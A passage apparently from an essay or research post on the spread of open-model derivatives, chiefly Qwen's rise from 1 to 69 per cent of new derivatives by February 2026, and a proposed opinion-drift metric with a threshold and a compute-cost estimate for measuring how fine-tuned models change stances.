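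Lambert and Brand come closer to counting real adaptations. They track new derivatives of the 1,500 language models they study, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies only converted to run on a local machine. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. Governments, by contrast, have mostly started from American models.

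More than two thirds of new derivatives therefore depended on one supplier, Alibaba. Big companies depend on Chinese suppliers too. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones.

Lambert and Brand group derivatives by who made the base model, not by who adapted it. If a church, a bank and a teenager each fine-tune Qwen, all three add to Alibaba's total. The count also gives a model retrained with new values the same weight as one trained to play chess. Spam distorted the figures for at least one month. The total also depends on how a derivative is defined. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name.

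In August 2026, Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, launched a dashboard that updates such counts daily by country and organisation (*Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*). The dashboard will quickly show if developers abandon Qwen, but it does not test the outputs of those developers' models.

### How to count changes of conduct

The 550-question test that Bhatia and colleagues used to measure drift in opinions could supply the missing part. If v(T)ₛ is again the probability that a model takes stance s on topic T, the change from a base model b to a derivative d could be

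Δ(d) = mean over topics T of ½ Σₛ | v_d(T)ₛ − v_b(T)ₛ |,

which is 0 if the two models take the same stances and 1 if they never do. Since training on unrelated text also shifts opinions, a derivative should count only if its Δ exceeds a threshold τ, set by retraining copies of the base model on neutral text. If u(d) is the number of people who use a derivative, the share of changed models' use that belongs to a type of maker m, such as charities, is

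share(m) = Σ u(d) for makers of type m / Σ u(d) for all makers,

where both sums include only derivatives with Δ(d) > τ.

Generating the answers is affordable. One derivative produces 825,000 tokens at five answers per question and 300 tokens per answer. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations to generate them, at two operations per weight per token. Doing this for 10,000 derivatives would take roughly 1,200 GPU-hours on A100s running at a tenth of their top speed, or $2,400 at an assumed $2 an hour. Classifying the 27.5 million answers would cost more, but a random sample of 500 derivatives would reduce the number of answers to about 1.4 million.

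The test would miss changes that its questions don't cover, such as whether an assistant defers to parents. It would also detect unintended changes, so researchers would need to read the models' descriptions or ask their makers to learn which changes were deliberate. Many makers would be hard to classify, because an account in a person's name may belong to an employee of a large company.

The number of users is the hardest figure to obtain. Hosting companies know how much text each model processes for their customers, and could publish totals by model without revealing conversations. Nobody has comparable figures for models that people run on their own machines. A clinic or a religious school may have chosen an open model so that no outsider could see how it was used.
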